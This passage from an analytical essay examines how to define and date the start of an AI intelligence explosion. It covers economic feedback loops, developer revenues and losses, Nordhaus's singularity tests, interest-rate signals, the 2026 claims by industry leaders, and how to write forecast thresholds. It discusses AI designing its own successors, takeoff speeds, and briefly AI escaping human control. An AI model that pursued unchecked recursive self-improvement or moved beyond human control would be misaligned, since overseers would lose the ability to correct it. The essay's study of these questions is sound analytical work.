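| Training | Better AI earns money for training compute and data | 0.3 |
| Research compute | Better AI earns money for experiments and AI researchers | 0.2 |

The research loop is too weak to accelerate progress alone, and so are the two economic loops, which add up to 0.5. Together, the three loops total 1.1, so progress accelerates. But if m fell below 0.4, the total would fall below 1. A price war between developers could lower m that far without any change in the technology.

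Output can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The company version is easier to satisfy, because a single developer can buy more chips without raising their price much. If every developer tries this, they bid up the price until someone builds more factories. The condition also assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output, and it leaves out the time needed to turn that money into a working data centre. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

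*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds a similar result in a model where the economy accumulates both data and capital, such as robots and data centres. Accumulating either alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both can produce a mathematical singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for economies with many linked fields of research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

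Nobody has measured the strength of the economic loops well enough to say whether the real total exceeds 1. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. These answers suggest a low m for the whole economy, though m could be much higher for a company that sells AI.

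Cunningham and colleagues' extended model includes the growth in compute that AI's earnings pay for, so they count a total above 1 as self-sustaining acceleration even if it depends on the economic loops. The stricter definition treats all growth in compute as an outside input, so it counts only the research loop.

### Which explosions need new factories

The amount of outside money an intelligence explosion needs depends on what AI has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three possibilities. In a **software explosion**, better algorithms, data and training methods are enough. An **AI-technology explosion** also needs AI to design better chips. A **full-stack explosion** needs AI and robots to make more chips as well, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

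| Type | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | New investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Little beyond the cost of running existing chips |
| AI-technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 75% | New chips and changes to existing factories |
| Full-stack | Years to build factories | 90% | Factories, robots, mines and power stations |

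The percentages are very rough estimates by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. They apply once AI has automated the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column is an inference from what each type has to build.

The type most likely to accelerate is therefore the one that needs the most money. Physical production has an advantage over research because a second set of robots can build as much as the first, whereas a second team of researchers may find that the first has already made the easy discoveries. But somebody has to pay for the first robots and factories before they can build more.

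Even a software explosion would have running costs. A company would have to pay for electricity, and chips used for research could not serve customers at the same time. If the explosion took a few months, a rich company could probably cover these costs from its reserves. On the stricter definition, only the software type could qualify as self-sustaining acceleration. The other two types could qualify if the chips that AI designs, makes or pays for count as part of the loop.

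The types could also follow one another. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, a software explosion improves efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows. Progress picks up again only after AI has improved chip technology or expanded production. Investors would have little influence over the first stage but a great deal over the second, because they could refuse to pay for the factories.

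### How much customers were paying in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but still covered less than half of the company's costs. The table uses figures from two articles on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) and *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Costs are calculated as revenue plus loss.

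| OpenAI | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 40% | 48% |

OpenAI's revenue covered a larger share of its costs than before, but the gap in dollars grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. The adjusted figures leave out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares in the third quarter. Including it would lower the share of costs covered to about 43 per cent. The accounts do not show exactly how much money investors had to supply, because an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses up. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's verdict that the company "remains far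 off from profitability".

Anthropic's revenue was higher than OpenAI's, at about $17 billion for the quarter, but the two companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The money cloud companies keep cannot pay for Anthropic's next training run. Revenue also does not show whether Anthropic's customers pay for its growth without a matching figure for costs.

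Reported revenue can also change abruptly. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a year. A threshold based on it could appear to be met in September but not in October.

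A developer can report a loss even when its models earn more than they cost, so a loss does not prove that the economic loop is too weak. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that earns $2 billion the following year, after the cost of running it, and spends $5 billion that same year training a successor. The developer reports a loss of $3 billion for the second year, although the first model earned twice its training cost. Customers have paid for part of the successor, and investors have paid for the rest because they expect it to do equally well. To tell whether AI is paying for its own growth, an observer would need the cost and earnings of each model, which developers do not usually publish.

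### Growth that investors pay for

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They suggest that m could instead measure how much a developer's budget grows when its AI improves, whether the money comes from sales or fundraising.

The difference matters because investors can change their minds faster than customers do. In the invented example, suppose customers contributed 0.2 of the 0.5 for m, and investors who put in more money whenever the models improved contributed the other 0.3. If those investors stopped responding to better models, m would fall to 0.2 and the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.8. Progress would stop accelerating even though the AI was as capable and useful to its customers as before.

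Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. But changes in share prices are not evidence that the technology has stopped improving or that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Spending on data centres also depends heavily on expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure would be about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 per cent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate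 because the companies' totals include spending outside the United States and on things other than AI.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this spending to make sense. In their model, AI then adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow. These figures are better evidence of what companies would need to believe than of what will happen, because the method assumes that the companies are investing sensibly. Companies can misjudge such investments, as telecommunications companies did in the 1990s.

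The same expectations can appear in several companies' accounts. Wachter and Wachter base part of their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending on commitments to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI pays a cloud company, the cloud company records the payment as income from a customer, even though some of the money may have come from OpenAI's investors. Someone who looked only at the cloud company's accounts would conclude that customers were paying for the expansion. A fair test requires tracing the money back to people and businesses that buy AI for their own use.

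### The $100 billion definition of AGI

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The definition mattered to both companies because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

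The contract referred to systems that *could* generate the specified profit, so someone had to predict what they would earn. Waiting for the actual profits would remove the guesswork, since accountants already know how to measure profit, and that seems easier to check than a comparison with human abilities. But waiting might delay the verdict by years.

Profit also depends on many things besides the AI. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A developer with little competition could make as much from a useful but unremarkable product. If several developers built machines that could do all human work, competition might drive prices so low that none of them made much profit, even as their customers benefited enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI chatbots are already worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn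 from them.

An AI company's models can become more capable while its losses grow. OpenAI made a larger adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, in a year when one of its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A test based on profit would have shown OpenAI moving further from AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. Under the new terms, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights would cover models developed after that point, until 2032. The panel gave the companies a way to settle a dispute, but it again required deciding what AGI means, which a profit figure had seemed to avoid.

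### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI's earnings were paying for ever faster growth, the effects should eventually reach the economy as a whole. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defines the singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he sets that boundary at growth of 20 per cent a year.

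His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Information capital improves quickly, while the supply of labour grows slowly or not at all. If the two are poor substitutes, the shortage of labour limits economic growth however good the computers become. If they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. The economy then consists mostly of computers that help make more and better computers, and the growth rate keeps rising. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10 per cent a year, this takes about 70 years.

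Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them and adds others.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's verdict, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but a century away | Strong evidence |
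| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

The Stanford researchers dropped the test comparing capital with output because they think the ratio could rise or fall. Companies might build up machines long before output grows, as they are doing with data centres, which would raise the ratio. But a fully automated economy would probably get more output from each machine, which would lower it.

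Of Stanford's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The researchers nevertheless see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and their caution is justified. They compare recent figures with a projection from the pre-2020 record that assumes its trend stopped in 2010. A series that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, and both of the strong indicators continue long upward trends that began well before today's AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would matter most in an economic singularity, remains close to normal.

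Even a rise in productivity growth would need further checking. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus workers after a disruption. That can happen without any new technology.

Economic tests like these are useful for checking claims that AI has transformed the economy, but they would probably detect an intelligence explosion too late to mark its start. A software explosion could be over in a year. Businesses would then need time to adopt the new systems, and statisticians would need several quarters of data to tell a change in the trend from an ordinary boom.

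### What interest rates should reveal

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.) People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill them. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

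A standard formula in economics makes the argument more precise:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + θ × expected growth − an allowance for uncertainty

The constant θ (theta) measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1, and the other two terms are zero, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 11 per cent.

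Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that, unless investors were badly mistaken, markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They also found that, historically, real rates had tended to be higher before periods of faster growth.

Later evidence has made the argument much less secure. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple argument predicts that rates would have risen if investors had seen the releases as signs of faster growth. The falls were largest around releases after which forecasters expected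 AGI sooner.

Under the simple formula, with θ at 2, this means that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It could also mean that investors had become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a world so rich that money no longer mattered. But Andrews and Farboodi describe other explanations in which investors expect faster growth. If most of the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, demand for safe bonds rises and interest rates fall. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explores another possibility, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer and more attractive.

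Rapid growth and low interest rates can go together in economic models. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Wachter and Wachter expect long-term growth of about 7 per cent, but the safe rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point because people facing an uncertain future want to hold safe assets.

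Low interest rates are therefore much weaker evidence against an approaching explosion than they seemed in 2023. High rates are not strong evidence for one either. The Stanford researchers counted the somewhat high real rates of July 2026 as mild evidence of a transformation, but heavier government borrowing could also have raised them. Bond prices do seem to respond to news about AI, but economists disagree on whether good news should push interest rates up or down. Until they agree, a threshold based on interest rates could give the wrong answer even if investors were right about the future.

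## Applying the criteria when they disagree

Interest rates are not the only signal that can mislead. The three criteria for the start of an intelligence explosion can also give different answers about the same machine. To compare them, each needs a single version:

- **Capability:** machines outperform the average adult at nearly all mental work.
- **Self-design:** AI systems can together do all the work of designing better successors, at no more than the cost of human researchers.
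- **Investment:** outside investors pay to build a machine's design because they prefer it to a human one.

The five situations in the table are invented. The last column concerns self-sustaining acceleration, which none of the criteria measures.

| Situation | Capability | Self-design | Investment | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the average adult but cannot do frontier research | Met | Not met | Not met | Unlikely |
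| A narrow system automates AI research | Not met | Met | Depends on its backers | Possible |
| Investors fund machine designs that fail | Not settled | Not met | Met | Unlikely |
| A state runs the whole loop with its own money | Met | Met | Not met | Possible |
| All three criteria are met and progress still slows | Met | Met | Met | No |

Suppose a company releases an assistant that learns bookkeeping or call-centre work faster than most people, but whose ideas for AI experiments are no better than a first-year student's. It meets the capability threshold, and many office workers might lose their jobs, but people still do the research behind the next model. The capability criterion gives a false alarm here because its threshold is set at the average adult. If the threshold required machines to surpass the best AI researchers, the assistant would fail all three criteria.

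The investment threshold gives a false alarm for a different reason. Suppose investors turn down several human teams and put $500 million into three machine-designed models, all of which perform worse than models already on sale. The investors still met the threshold on the day they signed.

A defence ministry with its own chips could run the self-design loop without any investors. Its machines might surpass every expert it employs and design one successor after another without ever meeting the investment threshold. Even if the definition counted the ministry as an investor, all three criteria would appear unmet to outsiders, who would see no deal and no published model. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

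Machines can also meet every criterion while progress slows. Each new design might earn its backers a good return even if each doubling of efficiency took a third longer than the last. Anthropic describes a related future in which AI's exponential trends turn out to be S-curves, and further progress requires a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. It thinks this unlikely because no trend it measures has slowed yet. But those trends come from a period when people directed the research and inputs were growing, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after machines took over the research.

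### When AI research speeds up and little else does

The narrow research system is the hardest of the five cases to judge. Suppose it is as good as a leading laboratory's staff at finding better training methods, and costs less, but cannot negotiate a contract or run a shop.

Cunningham and colleagues model this case by distinguishing *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which produces economic output. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. Algorithmic efficiency therefore accelerates under the same condition as before, a + bc > 1, but b and c now refer to narrow capability alone, so the system's poor negotiating does not affect the result.

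For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition needs another term:

a + bc + d > 1

The new term, d, shows whether efficiency gains keep raising broad capability as much as before. A one per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by some percentage, and d measures the proportional change in that percentage as efficiency grows. If the percentage stays the same, d is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If a shortage of data holds back the broader skills, d is negative.

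Suppose a + bc is 1.2 and d is −0.3, which makes the second total 0.9. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start. But each gain in efficiency now adds only an eighth as much to broad capability, so broad capability is growing at half its original rate. A laboratory could see its research results explode while its customers saw progress slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They admit that a clean split is a strong simplification. In practice, a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work with easily checked results, including much of mathematics and programming, and it might eventually spread to the remaining work.

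Anthropic predicts that AI able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to other sciences, and that robotics might quickly follow. This seems likely for skills that a system can practise quickly, because it could direct its research at its own weaknesses. It seems much less likely where feedback is slow, and Anthropic itself notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

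If a + bc stays above 1, the narrow system has started an intelligence explosion, at least in the abilities that AI research needs, and self-design is the criterion that detects it. That criterion suits someone worried about one developer pulling far ahead of the rest. The capability threshold is more useful for forecasting unemployment, because the narrow system does not affect most jobs.

### Any one, all three, or a series of stages

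If meeting any one criterion is enough, an explosion has begun in all five situations, including the ones with the bookkeeping assistant and the three failed models. Requiring all three criteria excludes those two false alarms, but it also excludes the narrow system and the ministry, where progress might be accelerating, and leaves only the situation in which progress slows.

That comparison is a little unfair to the stricter rule, because the table contains only awkward cases. A simple calculation gives a fairer picture. Suppose each criterion has a 10 per cent chance of being met when no explosion is under way, and an 80 per cent chance of being met in time when one is. If the criteria are independent, the rules perform as follows:

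| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of recognising a real explosion in time |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any of the three | 27% | 99% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

In practice, the criteria would not be independent, because a single impressive model could raise test scores, take over research tasks and attract investors in the same month. The more strongly the criteria are correlated, the less either combination differs from using one criterion alone.

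Whether to require any one criterion or all three depends on what happens once they are judged to be met. If a company only has to report to a regulator, false alarms do little harm and "any one" is reasonable. If the company has to stop training, a foolish investment could halt the work under "any one". "All three" would be worse in a different way, because a company could avoid the obligation by paying for its own chips.

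A third approach treats the criteria as successive stages in which machines surpass people, then design their successors, and then attract money for those designs. Good and Chalmers also expected capability to come before self-design. But the narrow system reaches self-design before general ability, the investors in the failed models pay before machines can do the work, and the ministry never reaches the investment stage. Someone who relied on the sequence could raise a false alarm at the first stage by assuming that the others must follow, or recognise an explosion late by waiting for a stage that never comes.

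It is better to record when each stage is reached, without assuming a fixed order. Readers learn much more from "Self-design in 2029, average adult not yet surpassed" than from "the explosion has begun", and they can use the record even if they disagree about how to define an explosion.

### The case against any starting point

Some writers think that looking for a threshold is a mistake. Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues that Good tied the explosion to the wrong event. Tyler says it requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and that people and machines working together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and machines also test programs, find errors and translate programmers' instructions into code. Tyler rejects the objection that people, whose individual intelligence is not rising, still design the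 machines. He argues that networks of people and machines do the designing, and that both the networks and the machines are improving.

He also doubts that progress will jump when people are no longer involved, because by then machines will be writing most of the code and people will be reviewing it less often as they come to trust it. This looks a lot like what is happening at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes. Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

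Tyler is right that the loop is much older than today's AI, but dating its start to the evolution of brains doesn't help anyone asking whether this decade is different. His prediction of a smooth handover is also less reassuring than it sounds, because progress could speed up abruptly even if people withdrew gradually. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the human share of the work from 5 to 1 per cent raises the limit on the overall speed-up from 20 times to 100.

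A post in Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, takes a position between Tyler's and Good's. In its account, researchers delegate a few tasks to one generation of models, which makes the next easier to build, and then delegate more to that one, rather than doing all the research themselves until a superintelligence takes over. The explosion could therefore begin before any superintelligence exists. This start is still blurred, but it is recent, and researchers can try to measure how much each generation helps with the next.

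The computer scientist Nick Szabo makes a more basic objection that the singularity is an incoherent and essentially religious idea. He accepts that computers have helped to improve computers since the first compilers, and that growth may be faster than exponential for a time, but he argues that physical limits eventually turn every such curve into an S-curve. He also thinks unpredictability cannot mark a singularity, because stock markets and the weather are already unpredictable. Finally, he doubts that there is any general intelligence to explode. Machines have taken over one operation after another, beginning with arithmetic, and he expects specialised machines to outcompete general ones in the marketplace.

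Szabo's point about physical limits rules out infinite growth, but an S-curve can rise a thousandfold before it flattens, and people worry about the steep part. His argument from specialisation is much weaker now that one language model can work on law, physics and software. He also thought that stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia would mean almost nothing to a computer, but today's models learn from such text. His argument that machines would improve fastest where an accurate simulation can score their attempts has held up better, and it is close to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

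Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI could transform the world but expects the change to be continuous. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a transformative AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already has enormous effects. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

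AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same ratio to history by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this standard, every later acceleration was gradual, including the Industrial Revolution. This gives Christiano's expectation only limited support, because the historical record contains no machines that do research.

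World output is a useful measure of how much AI has changed people's lives, but it responds late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows why by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.01 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by about 3 per cent in the first year, 4 per cent in the second, 11 per cent in the third and 78 per cent in the fourth. After two years the AI part is a hundred times as large, but growth in total output would not yet look unusual.

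A continuous process can also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but dangerous to ski down. In the forecast that the post discusses, Tom Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Dating a gradual change

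Recessions also begin gradually, as firms cut orders and staff over many months, yet economists find it useful to give them starting dates. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research picks the month in which economic activity peaked. The same approach counters Tyler's argument. People and machines may have been improving each other for decades, but an observer could still try to date when the improvements began to accelerate.

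The comparison also shows that a marker of this kind can identify a starting date long after the fact. The committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A year's delay doesn't matter to a historian, but a software explosion could be over in that time. Economists' markers also disagree. In the first half of 2022, US output as first reported fell for two quarters in a row, which meets a popular rule of thumb for a recession, but the committee never declared one.

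An intelligence explosion is harder to date than a recession for two reasons. The committee that dates recessions can compare a downturn with more than thirty earlier ones, but nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion. A recession also starts at a peak, where growth turns into decline, while accelerating progress has no peak at its start. The nearest equivalent is the point at which each doubling of AI ability starts to take less time than the last without any growth in outside inputs, and present data are too poor to locate it.

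The recession comparison justifies choosing a marker, but which one to choose is still a matter of convention. Different users may reasonably want different markers, and one that regulators can act on will probably have to come before anyone can confirm the acceleration.

### Testing the claims of 2026

The public statements of 2026 fall into three groups. Altman (in July), Musk, and Clark (in October) announced that the singularity had arrived. Hassabis described it as near, as did Altman in December. Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The table applies each reading to all three claims.

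| What "the singularity" means | "It has arrived" | "It is near" | "Not there yet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at many tasks | True | False, already passed | False |
| AI surpasses the average adult at nearly all mental work | Probably false in July, disputed since | Untestable without a date | Probably true in June, disputed since |
| AI can design its successors alone | False on published evidence | Untestable without a date | True on published evidence |
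| Investors fund companies that aim to automate AI research | True | False, already passed | False |
| Investors prefer machines' designs to people's | Untestable from outside | Untestable from outside | Untestable from outside |
| AI progress sustains its own acceleration | Probably false | Untestable without a date | Probably true |
| A gradual era with no stated beginning | Untestable | Untestable | Untestable |

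Whether AI matches the average adult is judged partly by tests of learning. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that on 24 July the best model scored 30.2 per cent on the latest ARC-AGI test, which measures how well AI can teach itself new skills from visual puzzles. People generally score close to 100 per cent. One such gap is enough for AI to fall short of a threshold that covers nearly all mental work, but developers have released stronger models since then.

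*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman placed humanity "in the singularity" in July, then told a podcast in December that it was "on the eve" of it. AI became more capable between the two dates, so the world could not have passed a fixed capability threshold by July and still been short of it in December. Altman must have changed either his assessment or what he meant by the term. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took the July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. That is true if AI only has to contribute to the work, but not if it has to do all of it.

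The December statement fits the self-design threshold better. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes Altman's doubts about whether people would be safe if developers "push the button on full RSI", his abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. Altman is treating full RSI as still to come. But "eve" doesn't specify a length of time, so he could keep using the word for years without being wrong.

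Whether Musk is right depends on the claim. His phrase "superhuman at many things" is true as worded. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) relays a news report that in November Musk welcomed people to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in self-driving software. Even if the figure is right, driving is a narrow ability that doesn't help a system design its successor. Musk also posted that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, which is false by Good's standard because people still outperform AI at choosing research goals.

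Whether Clark's claim that the singularity is here is true depends on how much faster science has to become. If groundbreaking results are enough, the claim is true of mathematics, but it is false if AI's effect on technology must already have raised productivity sharply across the economy. Nobody can settle the cases in between without a figure for "drastically". The claim is false by the self-design threshold, and Clark himself forecasts that AI will train its successor in the future, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reported.

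Some critics reach the right conclusion for a doubtful reason. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no because AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. "No" is correct by the self-design threshold, but a model that learned nothing after its release could still design a better one. Marcus considers a different meaning of "singularity", technology that has escaped human control, and replies that people can still switch the systems off. He adds that a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the attack as proof of lost control, but it doesn't address whether people or AI will design the next model.

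Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His criticism is too harsh for claims with a stated threshold, such as Anthropic's, but it is a fair objection to the gradual reading, which no observation could contradict.

Hassabis's "foothills" claim is the closest to a forecast. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes his reasons for thinking that this is "the beginning": agents are becoming useful, coding is starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics are speeding up. All of these are compatible with progress continuing for a long time or soon levelling off. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis expected people to recognise the foothills ten years from now. On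 that reading, his claim can't be tested today, but it will look wrong if AGI has not arrived by 2036.

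## Writing a threshold that a forecast can be settled on

A forecast like Hassabis's is hard to test even with a date attached, because people in 2036 could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Redwood Research faced the same problem with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Redwood had to work out what would prove the prediction true or false before judging how likely it was. Redwood also wished Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, which would have shown earlier whether the forecast was on course.

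### The drafting procedure

The purpose of a definition determines which mistakes matter most. Someone who wants an early warning can put up with false alarms, while a historian can wait years for better data and then revise the date. A rule that halts training needs evidence that officials can get in time, and it must be hard for companies to evade. Both sides of a bet need to know on a fixed day who has won.

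Once the purpose is clear, the writer has seven things to specify:

1. **System:** whether one model must qualify alone, or a company's systems together.
2. **Measure:** what an observer would record, such as a test score, a share of the work or a payment.
3. **Level:** the value that counts, including which humans set the standard and at what cost.
4. **Duration:** how long the result must last, or how often someone must repeat it.
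5. **Evidence:** which tests, records or public statements count.
6. **Deadline:** one date for the event and a later one for the evidence.
7. **Judge:** who decides, and what happens if nobody can tell.

### Early signs and late ones

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person about a day. In Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), forecasters estimate when an AI will reach that score on these tasks within 8 to 32 hours, and their median estimate at one point was March 2027. The question is easy to settle because a score is a number, but the answer may not be very informative.

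METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace before 2029. Both groups thought they would learn little from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, since many already expected one by 2027. One participant warned that developers would end up training for the test, even unintentionally. The superforecasters would have learned more from AI beating people at open-ended, month-long research projects, which would have raised their median forecast from 8 to 18 per cent. The experts' median would barely have moved from 20 per cent.

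The length of task that AI can complete is another early sign. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. An observer could therefore see task length increase for years without knowing how much further it had to rise.

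Late signs are closer to the event but leave less time to act. METR's threshold for a threefold acceleration requires six years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, within a two-year period that ends before 2029. Suppose progress continues at the old rate until July 2027 and then triples. The two years to the end of 2028 will contain only five years' worth of progress (0.5 + 3 × 1.5), so the answer will be no, even though progress will have been three times as fast for 18 months.

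A regulator could order an inspection when an AI system scores highly on month-long projects, and reserve stricter measures until it has evidence about the pace of AI progress.

### An intelligence explosion before 2035

Manifold is a play-money prediction market where prices serve as probabilities. Its question *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* stood at 59 per cent at one point, with only a handful of traders. Under the question's definition, AI must reach AGI, enter a rapid cycle of recursive self-improvement, far exceed people in most cognitive domains, and profoundly affect society. A brief leap followed by a plateau does not count.

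The definition combines the capability threshold with self-improvement, so a narrow system that automated AI research would not be enough by itself. The examples of evidence are much looser. One is language models that continuously train on their own synthetic data with limited human help. Developers already train models on text that other models wrote, so a lenient judge could count this example as met today, while a strict judge would treat it as one piece of evidence and wait until every part of the definition was met.

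The deadline is also ambiguous. Suppose an explosion starts in November 2034 and the first convincing data appear in March 2035. The opening sentence of the criteria supports a yes, because the explosion was taking place before 2035, but a later sentence supports a no, because there was no consensus or compelling evidence by 1 January. A separate, later deadline for the evidence would have removed this ambiguity and given the judge time to rule out a plateau.

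### AGI on Metaculus

Some 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and by late 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. About a year earlier it had been October 2033, on the page for the question that Matthew_Barnett opened in 2020. The criteria, which Manifold's copy of the question reproduces, require a single system to do four things:

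- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it
- direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car
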